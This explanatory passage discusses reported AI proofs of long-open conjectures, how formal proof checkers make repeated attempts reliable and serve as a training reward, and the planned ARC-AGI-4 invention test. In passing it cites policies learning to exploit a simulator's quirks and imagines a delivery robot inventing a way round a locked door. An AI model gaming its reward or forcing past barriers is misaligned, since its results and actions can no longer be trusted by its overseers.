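OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by links, if removing any single link would never split off part of the network, some collection of closed loops passes along every link exactly twice. Faisal names two more results that the Foundation singled out at the end of the year. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when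 an outside force acts on it.

These proofs were not in any training data, so they are strong evidence that an AI system can reach results no person had imagined. Each proof is also the kind of product that Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires, because it was hard to predict but mathematicians can learn from it.

Mathematics has an unusual advantage, however, because it is possible to check an answer without knowing it beforehand. Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

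$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct proof. A program that checks every step of a formal proof will find it and reject the rest. Without a checker, the system would have to pick an attempt more or less at random, and its chance of being right would still be about 1%. A checker can therefore make a system that succeeds occasionally more reliable, although attempts by the same model are not really independent, and no number of attempts will help if a problem needs an idea that the model never has.

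The same check can serve as a reward in training. This makes mathematics a kind of scenario space, where the learner can practise on as many problems as anyone can generate. It also has no reality gap, because a correct proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and these are valid outside the computer too. The learner therefore cannot exploit the checker in the way that Peng and colleagues warned policies learn to exploit a simulator's quirks. The main risk is that someone states the theorem wrongly.

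*ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. The paper describes this dependence as a sign of weakness, since people can reason about subjects they know little about. Mathematics meets both conditions about as well as any field could. A delivery robot that invents a way round a locked door has no exact way to check its idea before acting, and a bad idea may damage something.

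People also chose the problems. The Riemann hypothesis was famous long before any AI worked on it, so the proof shows that a system can reach a distant goal but doesn't show that it can tell which goals are worth having. The mathematicians who first stated these conjectures made that judgment, which is harder to score because nobody can check whether a question is correct.

The Foundation wants its next test, ARC-AGI-4, to address this, and plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Scoring it will probably be difficult. The Foundation set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by watching ten people play each game, but an idea that several of ten testers come up with in 20 minutes is unlikely to be very new. The Foundation will also need a way to recognise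 good ideas that the test's designers never had. In September, ARC Prize still listed how to evaluate open-ended innovation among the questions it was exploring.
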